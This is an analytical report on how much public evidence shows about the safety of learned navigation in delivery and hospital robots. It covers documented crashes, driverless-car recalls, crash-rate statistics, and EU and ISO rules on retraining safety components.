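In *The STRANDS Project*, Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016) set out to keep a robot running for weeks without a break. They managed seven days in 2014 and 28 days in 2015, in a run that ended when the motors stopped responding to commands. Of the seven runs in 2015, one ended because a decorator switched the robot off, two because of bugs in the project's own software, four because of other software or hardware faults, and none because of a collision.

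The robot received a lot of human help during the 28 days. A run ended only if the robot could not recover from a failure or an expert had to step in without the robot asking. When something pressed the robot's bumper, a switch cut off its drive, and the robot asked people nearby, on its screen and by voice, to push it free. This help did not end the run. The robots of 2015 made the following attempts to recover from failures.

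| Failure | Successful attempts | Unsuccessful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Bumper pressed | 177 | 148 |
| No valid path | 707 | 993 |
| Stuck on carpet | 16 | 247 |

A recovery attempt was successful if the robot did not fail again within a minute or a metre, so one incident could involve many unsuccessful attempts. If each successful bumper recovery ended a separate incident, the robots had 177 bumper incidents in 67.7 km, or about 2.6 per kilometre. This is not a collision rate, because some of the incidents may have been people leaning on the robot. At that rate, a delivery robot that drove 5 km a day would need somebody to free it about 13 times daily.

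The robots learned from experience which routes worked, and also learned models of people and objects. They avoided obstacles using the dynamic window approach with live depth measurements. They located themselves on a map that engineers made at the start and never updated. The map worked because walls, which stayed in place, dominated the sites, and because the robots also corrected their position each time they docked to charge. Hawes and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed map seems a strange choice for a changing building.

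A large total distance can also be made up of short runs. Hawes and colleagues compare their robots with the four CoBots, which covered 1,006 km over three years, nearly nine times as far. But the CoBots covered that distance in 3,199 runs that averaged 23 minutes. Runs that short give little evidence about faults that build up over days, such as a slowly drifting position estimate.

These three deployments are only weak evidence for learned navigation. They show that robots with hand-designed obstacle avoidance can work for weeks or months if they move slowly and people nearby can free them. A learned detector in the same exhibition hall could miss a new kind of stool, and the 870 recorded failures do not show how often that would happen.

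### Delivery fleets and their remote drivers

Small delivery robots have covered far greater distances on pavements, according to the companies' own figures. Starship Technologies, an Estonian company, claims 24 million km and 11 million deliveries in seven countries, according to a news agency report in Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026). The California company Coco Robotics claims more than a million miles. Its competitor Serve Robotics says in CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter* that its robots have made hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without a serious incident, but gives no distance.

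People in an office remotely drive the robots for some of that distance. Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, says in ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety* that the robots generally move autonomously and an office team takes over when necessary. He says the team cannot constantly watch all of the several thousand robots. How Coco controls its robots is less clear. IBTimes Singapore's *Counting the Collisions* describes them as remotely piloted, but it gets other facts about the company wrong, and Popular Science describes the same robots as autonomous.

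How people and software divide the driving affects what can be concluded from a fleet's mileage. Suppose people took over for the hardest 2% of a million miles, mostly at awkward crossings. The software may have driven the other 980,000 miles without a crash because a person handled the dangerous parts, and those miles would not show what it does at such crossings if nobody takes over in time. To judge the software, an outsider would need to know the autonomous mileage, the number of takeovers and the reason for each.

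An accident record also needs to show whether a person or software was driving the robot. In 2017 a turning car hit a Starship robot that had started to cross a street in Tallinn on a green light. Postimees' *Kaua kardetud video* reports that a person was controlling the robot at the time, so the accident isn't evidence for or against its navigation software.

Companies and their critics also disagree about what counts as an incident, so a count of "serious" incidents can omit an injury that one side considers minor. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* describes a man who tripped over a Serve robot while running for a bus in the autumn of 2025 and needed stitches and a tetanus injection. Serve responded that he had walked away without visible marks, though it later processed a claim for him.

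In 2025, Coco and Serve robots drove a combined total of nearly 30,000 miles in Chicago, and the companies reported a handful of safety incidents to the city. If a handful means five, that is about 170 incidents per million miles. Coco claims a much lower rate of one collision "with a structure like this" in a million miles, but that covers only one kind of event. The incidents reported to the city include a robot recovered from a canal and three robots that somebody had flipped over, so neither figure is an overall collision rate.

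### Two Chicago bus shelters

In March 2026, delivery robots from Serve and Coco broke the glass of two Chicago bus shelters. The Serve robot went through a side panel in the West Town district. The Spokesman-Review and Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* date this to Sunday, while Popular Science dates it to Monday, 23 March. The Coco robot hit a shelter in Old Town on Tuesday, 24 March. The companies reported no injuries and agreed to pay for the glass.

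Lasers and cameras are known to have trouble detecting glass, which could explain why the Serve robot didn't stop but not why it turned towards the shelter. In the videos that Popular Science describes, the robot had driven almost halfway past the shelter when it suddenly turned. A wrong position estimate, a planning error or a remote driver's mistake could have caused the turn. The Coco robot also reportedly swerved. At Coco's top speed of about 5 mph, a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 2.5 m to stop, so one that swerves beside a shelter may have too little room even if its sensors detect the glass.

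Less than two weeks earlier, Coco had announced that it would start using a new positioning system from Niantic Spatial. The system locates a robot by comparing camera images with a map, and its developers trained it partly on pictures from players of the game Pokémon Go. Some people online suspected that the system was connected to the crash. Coco told Popular Science that it was still integrating the system and that the cause of the crash was unrelated to geolocation.

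The timing alone is weak evidence against the new system. If a company announces some change to its robots every month, a crash on a random day has nearly a 50% chance of falling within two weeks after an announcement. Coco's denial is also inconclusive, because the company ruled out one cause without naming another. Serve and Coco both said they were investigating, and neither publicly gave a cause. IBTimes Singapore suggests that poor maps of American pavements may be partly to blame, but gives no evidence that they played a part at either shelter.

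We therefore cannot tell whether a learned component failed in either crash. The companies could answer much of this question by publishing the software version, the distances the robot measured in the last few seconds before the crash, and whether a person was steering.

### A red light in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot developed by Starship and operating for the delivery company Bolt drove onto a pedestrian crossing in central Tallinn in front of a city bus. The driver braked hard but still hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. According to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, the bus company said the driver and other road users had confirmed that the robot entered on a red light. The company said up to nine people were injured. It also said that no passenger had asked for an ambulance, though one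 later complained of a health problem.

The people hurt were inside the bus, and the robot touched none of them. This accident would not appear in a safety record limited to people hit by robots.

Several outlets reported that the robot had fled, but Aaviksoo disputes this in ERR News. He says the robot contacted the office team, which moved it off the road, and that it then waited by the kerb. According to him, it stayed at the scene for about ten minutes.

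In El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, Starship's Aaviksoo says that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the robot. The pedestrian and vehicle signals also lined up from its position, which made them harder to tell apart. He adds that the robot's light sensor did not work properly, and that the robot may have decided to cross partly because no vehicles were approaching.

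These explanations would require different repairs. A faulty sensor would affect only one robot and could be replaced. If the software confuses a billboard with a signal, every robot with the same software could make the same mistake wherever a billboard stands behind a crossing. If the problem is how the signals line up, the software might not need to change, because the robot could wait a metre further to the side and see them apart.

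Starship has not said how its robots read traffic lights, but reading one in a camera image nearly always involves a learned component. If Starship's robots use one, this is probably the clearest public case of a learned safety component failing in long service. The check for traffic should have caught the mistake, but the robot apparently classified the road as clear while a bus was coming, so both checks failed.

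Starship says its robots had passed this crossing over 4,000 times without an accident. Most of those passes probably took place in daylight or on a green signal, so the overall rate of one failure in about 4,000 passes may understate the risk in the conditions of the accident. If only 100 passes involved a red signal in the dark with the billboard lit, the failure rate in those conditions would be about one in 100. Estonia's clocks had gone back an hour the day before the accident, which moved the 6 p.m. rush hour from dusk into full darkness. The timing may be a coincidence, but the company could test in advance for a change that happens every year.

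Starship took the crossing off its delivery routes while it investigated, according to *Робот Starship попал в аварию и «сбежал» с места ДТП* (2026). This protected people at that crossing immediately and required no retraining. Aaviksoo told ERR News that the lasting improvements would be mainly in the software. If they include retraining the component that reads signals, Starship will need to check that its robots are still as safe at the crossings they already handle well.

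An earlier collision of this kind happened in April 2020, when a robot waiting on a pavement in another part of Tallinn started to cross while a turning bus was already a third of the way past it, and hit the bus's wheel. Nobody was hurt. The driver told Postimees, in *Невозможное возможно?*, that the robot company's representative at first insisted such a thing could not happen, and accepted that it had only after watching the video.

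The number of other accidents is unknown. In Postimees' *Рассеянный водитель на перекрестке врезался в робота-курьера. Кто виноват?*, an insurer calls such collisions rare, but according to the article, nobody in Estonia keeps separate statistics on delivery robots. The country's Transport Administration had no record of a delivery robot accident with casualties before October 2026, and it told ERR News that people may not have reported some incidents to the police. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) mentions a lawsuit against Starship in which a 73-year-old woman in Arizona alleges that a robot knocked her down and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. Without a reliable count of accidents, the accident rate over Starship's 24 million km cannot be reliably calculated.

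### Driverless-car recalls

Driverless cars have better public records of accident causes. In the United States, companies must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which publishes the reports. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has filed two recalls involving fixed obstacles.

In June 2024 Waymo recalled the software on 672 cars after an empty car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. The pole stood level with the road, with no kerb in front of it. Waymo found that the software had given the pole too low a score for the damage a collision would cause, and that the map lacked a hard edge between the roadway and the poles. It corrected both the scoring and the map.

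The car had apparently detected the obstacle but misjudged it. Tests that only measure whether a detector finds objects would not reveal this mistake. Of the two corrections, the higher damage score for poles applies in every street, while the new edge on the map protects only one alley and becomes outdated if that alley is rebuilt.

In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 cars because it might not avoid gates, chains and similar barriers. The company had identified 16 collisions with such barriers between 2022 and late 2024, none with injuries. Every car had the corrected software by the time of the recall.

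A gate can block an open driveway within seconds, and a chain is so thin that few laser beams hit it. Hospitals and warehouses also have gates and chains. The 16 collisions were spread over more than two years, while the company's fleet drove a large and growing distance. A weakness with one type of object can therefore take a long time to show up, even in a fleet with expensive sensors.

A recall report describes the hazard that an update removes, but it does not have to list anything the update makes worse. Waymo's reports also do not identify which faulty parts were learned. They are useful to a developer mainly as a list of objects to test robots against: poles without a kerb, closed gates and hanging chains.

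### What one crash in a million miles proves

Coco's claim of one shelter crash in a million miles suggests a rate of one per million. The true rate could be far from that. Assume that crashes happen independently and at a constant rate of λ per million miles. The probability of exactly k crashes in a million miles is then

λᵏ·e^(−λ)/k!

A 95% interval leaves out rates so low or so high that the result would be surprising. At the lower limit, the chance of one crash or more is only 2.5%:

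1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.03

At the upper limit, the chance of one crash or none is only 2.5%:

e^(−λ)·(1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.6

The data are therefore consistent with any rate between about 0.03 and 5.6 such crashes per million miles. A fleet that drives 50,000 miles a month would have one every 66 years at the lower limit and one every three and a half months at the upper limit. A city council would probably accept the lower rate but not the upper one.

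Coco announced its mileage because a crash had just happened, which changes the calculation slightly. If a company drives until its first crash and then counts the miles, the upper limit is 3.7 crashes per million miles, since at that rate it would have only a 2.5% chance of driving a million miles before crashing. The upper limit is still more than a hundred times the lower limit.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because robots in a fleet share software, maps and instructions. At the end of August 2026, several Coco robots left their station in Chicago and blocked a pavement. The company told ABC7 Los Angeles that a deployment error had made them all reroute at the same time (*Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). That error caused only an obstruction, but one that made ten robots misread the same new type of barrier could cause ten crashes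 in a day, after a million miles without any. When crashes cluster, the true range is wider than the formula gives.

Nor is the rate constant if the surroundings change, for instance if the city replaces its bus shelters with a frameless design.

### An update restarts the count

Suppose a fleet drives 50,000 miles in a month without a crash. If its crash rate is λ per million miles, the chance of a crash-free month is e^(−0.05·λ). This chance falls to 5% when λ is about 60, so we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 60 crashes per million miles. In general, when a fleet has had no crashes, the 95% upper limit on its crash rate is about three divided by the distance driven.

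| Miles without a crash | Time at 50,000 miles a month | Upper limit per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 month | 60 |
| 600,000 | 1 year | 5 |
| 3 million | 5 years | 1 |
| 30 million | 50 years | 0.1 |

The times in the table assume that the software stays the same. If the company installs a new version every month, the current version never accumulates more than 50,000 miles, and its own record never brings the limit below 60. To claim a lower limit, the company has to count miles from earlier versions. This is reasonable only if the updates did not make the robots more dangerous, which cannot be assumed when the question is whether updating is safe.

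An update might raise a version's true crash rate from one to 20 per million miles. In its month of service, the updated version would have one crash on average, but a 37% chance of having none. The earlier version would have a 95% chance of a month without a crash. A crash-free month is therefore only about two and a half times as likely with the earlier version, even though the updated version crashes 20 times as often.

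Smaller changes take far longer to detect. If an update doubled the rate from one to two per million miles, the company would need about ten million miles to have more than an 80% chance of noticing, even if it knew the old rate exactly and both rates stayed constant. At 50,000 miles a month, that would take almost 17 years.

Installing the new version on a tenth of the robots first limits the harm it can do but also weakens the test. A tenth of the fleet drives only 5,000 miles a month, so a month without a crash gives an upper limit of 600 crashes per million miles. This kind of trial is good at exposing severe faults, such as robots driving into every glass shelter, but nearly useless for finding rare ones.

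A company can learn faster from more frequent events than crashes, such as emergency stops, bumper contacts and takeovers by the office team. If robots need a takeover once every 100 miles, there will be about 500 takeovers in 50,000 miles, and a 25% increase would be noticeable within a month. But the number of takeovers depends on when the office team chooses to step in, and a robot that fails to detect glass will hit it without first triggering a takeover or an emergency stop.

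Engineers can run the old and new versions on recorded drives to find safety regressions in a detector, and the same comparison lets the company reuse some of its old mileage. If the new version gives the same commands on 99% of a million recorded miles, and the streets have not changed, the old record is still fairly good evidence for those miles, and engineers can concentrate on the other 10,000. This works only if the company kept the recordings and noted which software version was running and whether a person was driving.

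## How safety rules treat a learned component that changes

A robot's approval applies to a particular version of its software, so an update may require new approval. Many makers of driverless trucks avoid this problem by keeping learned software out of the system that formally protects people. The truck may navigate with a learned policy, but a separate certified laser scanner stops it, and updating the policy doesn't change the scanner. Approval is harder when the learned component itself has to protect people.

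### How long a scanner's protective field has to be

A safety scanner sweeps a laser beam across a horizontal plane near the floor. An engineer defines a protective field, a fixed zone in that plane ahead of the truck. The truck brakes when anything enters this field, so the scanner does not need to recognise the object.

The field must be at least as long as the distance the truck covers before it stops. For a speed v, a reaction time t and a braking rate a, this is

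v·t + v²/(2a)

At 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², the truck travels 0.45 m before the brakes act and 1.125 m while braking. The field therefore has to be 1.575 m long, plus margins for measurement errors and worn brakes. At 0.5 m/s, 0.275 m is enough before margins, so a truck can switch to a shorter field when it slows down in a narrow aisle. The formula assumes that the person ahead stands still. Someone walking towards the truck at 1 m/s could cover another 1.8 m in the 1.8 seconds it takes to stop from 1.5 m/s.

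Moving a chair does not affect this protection, because the field travels with the truck, but a change in the floor does affect it. If new polish halves the braking rate, the truck needs 2.7 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. With the old field of 1.575 m, it would hit a stationary obstacle at about 1.1 m/s.

Like other lasers mounted near the floor, the scanner can miss glass, table tops and downward staircases. If only a learned camera-based detector can recognise these hazards, people's safety depends on that detector.

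ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless trucks, sets performance levels for functions such as detecting people and braking, according to Pilz, a maker of safety equipment. A performance level limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. Level d, a common level for scanners that protect people, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can estimate this rate from the failure rates of the scanner's parts. That method does not work for a learned detector, because it can miss a trolley even when its electronics are working. Showing the same rate by trials alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 robots running day and night for a year.

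### What a manufacturer must show before selling a robot in Europe

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Some older guides give 14 January, the date before the regulation was corrected (IBF Solutions lists the correction).

Under the regulation, a manufacturer must assess the robot's risks over its lifetime, design it to meet a list of safety requirements, and keep a technical file with the test results. If an autonomous robot's safety depends on sensor data, the file must also describe, where appropriate, the data and how the system was developed, tested and validated. The manufacturer then completes a conformity assessment, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark.

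An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed, protected zone or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and any other obstacle that could create a danger. Some machines need both. A hospital cannot fence off its corridors, so its robots need the detection devices. Such obstacles include a glass partition if hitting it could hurt somebody, and a laser scanner alone may not detect one. The robot must be able to stop safely under all the ground conditions the manufacturer allows for, so the manufacturer must either account for polished floors or exclude them.

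Who carries out the conformity assessment depends on the product.

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Safety component with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, sold separately or built in | Always involves an independent body |
| Protective device that detects people | The manufacturer alone, if the device follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise with an independent body |
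| Machine or component in none of the listed categories | The manufacturer alone |

A harmonised standard is a European standard whose reference the European Union has published in its Official Journal. A product that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence that it does not.

### The undefined term "self-evolving"

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A robot such as LiReN, which changes its own weights while it works, would clearly qualify if the changing part served a safety function. A detector that engineers trained once and then froze is harder to classify. The text fits a narrow reading, which covers only components that change after sale, better than a broad one, which also counts changes during training. It requires manufacturers to assess the "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour, and it lists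 self-evolving safety components separately from safety software in general.

Under the narrower reading, the same frozen person detector could be assessed differently depending on whether it is sold separately or built into a robot, even though it does the same job. Sold as a separate device, it would belong in the second row of the table. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that harmonised standards on AI are not yet available under the regulation, so the detector's maker would probably need an independent body to assess it anyway. But a robot maker that built the same network into its own robot might be able to assess it alone, because the entry for built-in systems covers only self-evolving ones.

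Robots that learn at work face a stricter requirement. Even during the learning phase, their control systems must prevent the machine or an operator from changing settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. Since retraining can cause safety regressions, the manufacturer would have to show that no permitted update could make the robot dangerous. None of the trials of self-updating robots described earlier came close to showing this. A robot could still learn which routes are quickest, provided a fixed safety function limited its movements.

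Manufacturers must also build in a log of interventions and safety software versions that covers the five years after each upload. Self-evolving systems must keep data on their safety decisions for one year. After a crash, these records could show which software was running, but the regulation makes them available to national authorities with a reasoned request, not to the public.

### What happens when the model is replaced

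Under the Machinery Regulation, an independent body can approve a detector by type-examination, in which it studies the design and tests a specimen. If the manufacturer later retrains the detector in a way that may affect its conformity, the manufacturer must inform the body and obtain an addition to the certificate. The body carries out the tests it considers necessary, but the regulation does not prescribe a regression test. A detector that has started to miss wheelchairs could therefore pass if the body tests only its average performance.

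A certificate lasts at most five years, so freezing a model does not preserve its approval indefinitely. The manufacturer must ask for a review when the approved type changes, when the technical state of the art changes, or before the certificate expires. A change in a customer's building does not trigger a review. But the robot must still be safe in reasonably foreseeable conditions, and a manufacturer can foresee that a hospital will move its furniture and replace its lamps. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its robot no longer meets the requirements must correct, withdraw or recall the robot.

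A different rule covers changes that the manufacturer did not plan. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" in the course of their work takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to repeat the conformity assessment. A change is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Somebody makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has been sold or put into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
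3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. It requires either new protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

For example, a hospital's technicians might fine-tune the detector on photographs of new trolleys without the manufacturer's knowledge, and the detector might then miss wheelchairs. This change meets the first three conditions. It also meets the fourth if the remedy is an additional scanner connected to the safety controls. If reinstalling the old weights solves the problem, the change arguably does not meet the fourth condition, although the robot was just as dangerous in the meantime. The manufacturer should have blocked such changes.

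Monthly updates that the manufacturer planned from the start are not substantial modifications. They still have to be safe, and an update to a type-approved component may need an addition to its certificate.

### The AI Act after July 2026

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, would originally have applied its technical requirements for high-risk systems directly to learned safety components in machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few provisions apply, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

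Those additions could matter more for environment drift than anything now in the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has to reflect in them the AI Act's rules on risk management, data quality, accuracy, logging, the reporting of serious incidents and the monitoring of a system's performance after sale. That monitoring could reveal that a frozen detector has become less reliable in a refitted ward. Until the additions apply, which may be a year and a half after the Machinery Regulation takes effect, manufacturers work under its existing requirements. They can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show conformity, once those standards exist.

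Under another article of the AI Act, on conformity assessment, some changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider set them out in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The Commission does not have to copy this article. The Machinery Regulation's definition of substantial modification already excludes changes that the manufacturer planned, but a robot maker would still benefit from clear rules on how precisely it must describe future retraining.

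The industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the amendment in *AI omnibus* (2026) because manufacturers no longer face two conformity assessments. It estimates that this saves a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in the first year. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, the amendment came at short notice and long remained contentious. EUROGIP points out that the amendment's effect depends on requirements the Commission has yet to write.

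The Digital Omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but software meant only for automation or convenience does not. A company could therefore describe its learned policy as automation and name the laser scanner as the safety component. This is reasonable where the scanner can stop the robot in time, but much less convincing where only the policy can detect the obstacle, such as a glass door.

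### What four standards ask about drift and retraining

ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the current edition of ISO 3691-4, has sections on detecting people in the truck's path, testing that detection, preparing the zones where trucks operate and modifying a truck. None of its headings mentions machine learning, retraining or regression tests, although the standard lists autonomous mobile robots among the trucks it covers. Detection tests that suit a laser scanner may also be a poor check of a learned detector. If a tester puts a cylinder in the truck's path to represent a leg, a scanner that stops for it will probably stop for a real leg too, but a learned detector might recognise only one of the two.

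Pilz adds that the standard covers validation of the automated functions at the truck's final operating site. If the site is later rearranged, the results can become out of date. An annex in *STN EN ISO 3691-4* (2024), published by Slovakia's standards office, relates the standard's European edition to the old directive, so that edition also needs work before it fits the new law.

ISO 13482 more closely fits a robot that works among patients and visitors. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots, and addresses hazards from wrong autonomous decisions and navigation errors. It predates the widespread use of learned detectors and gives no procedure for retraining them.

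Under UL 4600, an American standard written mainly for driverless vehicles, the developer writes a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. After a change, the developer has to work out which claims it affects. The developer also tracks measurements during operation that show whether the claims still hold. A safety case might claim that a detector misses fewer than 1% of beds. If the miss rate reaches 3% under new lamps, that claim fails even though nobody has changed the software. The developer chooses the acceptable miss rate, so the standard's usefulness depends on how good the argument is and who checks it.

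ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses how to use AI in safety functions. It treats drift as a source of risk and describes protective designs, such as a conventional function that supervises a learned one. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance, not requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to include requirements.

| Standard | Drift after approval | Retraining and regression tests |
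|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | Prepared zones and validation on site | General section on truck modification |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | General hazards from surroundings and navigation errors | No specific procedure |
| UL 4600 | Measurements in service that test the safety case | Review of every claim that a change affects |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance on drift as a risk | Guidance only |

Of the four, UL 4600 offers the most complete answer to changing surroundings, but it was not written for hospital robots.

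### The dispute over freezing and updating

Supporters of freezing argue that test results are evidence only about the version engineers tested. A frozen detector builds a record under one version number, and investigators can reproduce its mistakes. A monthly update could introduce a fault that no one has looked for, and the approval body could hardly repeat every test each month.

Supporters of updating reply that evidence also goes out of date when the surroundings change. A certificate based on tests under the old lamps is weak evidence of how the detector will perform under the new ones. If engineers know a version is faulty, they argue, keeping it because it is certified would protect the manufacturer more than the patients.

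Whether it is safer to wait for approval or to update immediately depends on which hazards each choice affects. Suppose new lamps raise a detector's miss rate for beds from 1% to 3%, and approval of an update takes 90 days. If the robot meets 100 beds a day, the frozen detector misses 180 more beds during the wait than it would have under the old lamps. If the manufacturer instead installs the update immediately, the detector returns to its old miss rate for beds but, as in the earlier example, misses three-quarters of wheelchairs. At two wheelchairs a day, it misses about 135 over the same 90 days. The second outcome is probably worse, because wheelchairs are usually occupied. A separate wheelchair test would have revealed the regression before installation.

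The hospital can limit both risks by closing the ward to the robot or lowering the robot's speed while engineers test the update, much as Starship took the Tallinn crossing off its routes. Somebody has to notice the problem first, for example through a monitor or regular tests on site. Manufacturers can also make the robot depend less on the learned detector. A downward-facing distance sensor can detect a staircase without training, and a scanner can prevent collisions with many beds and wheelchairs that the detector misses.

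The Machinery Regulation offers full quality assurance as an alternative to type-examination. An independent body approves and supervises the manufacturer's system for design, production and testing. This suits frequent retraining better, because the approved system can include a fixed set of regression tests for every new version. It also places more trust in the manufacturer, since the independent body may never have tested the version in use.
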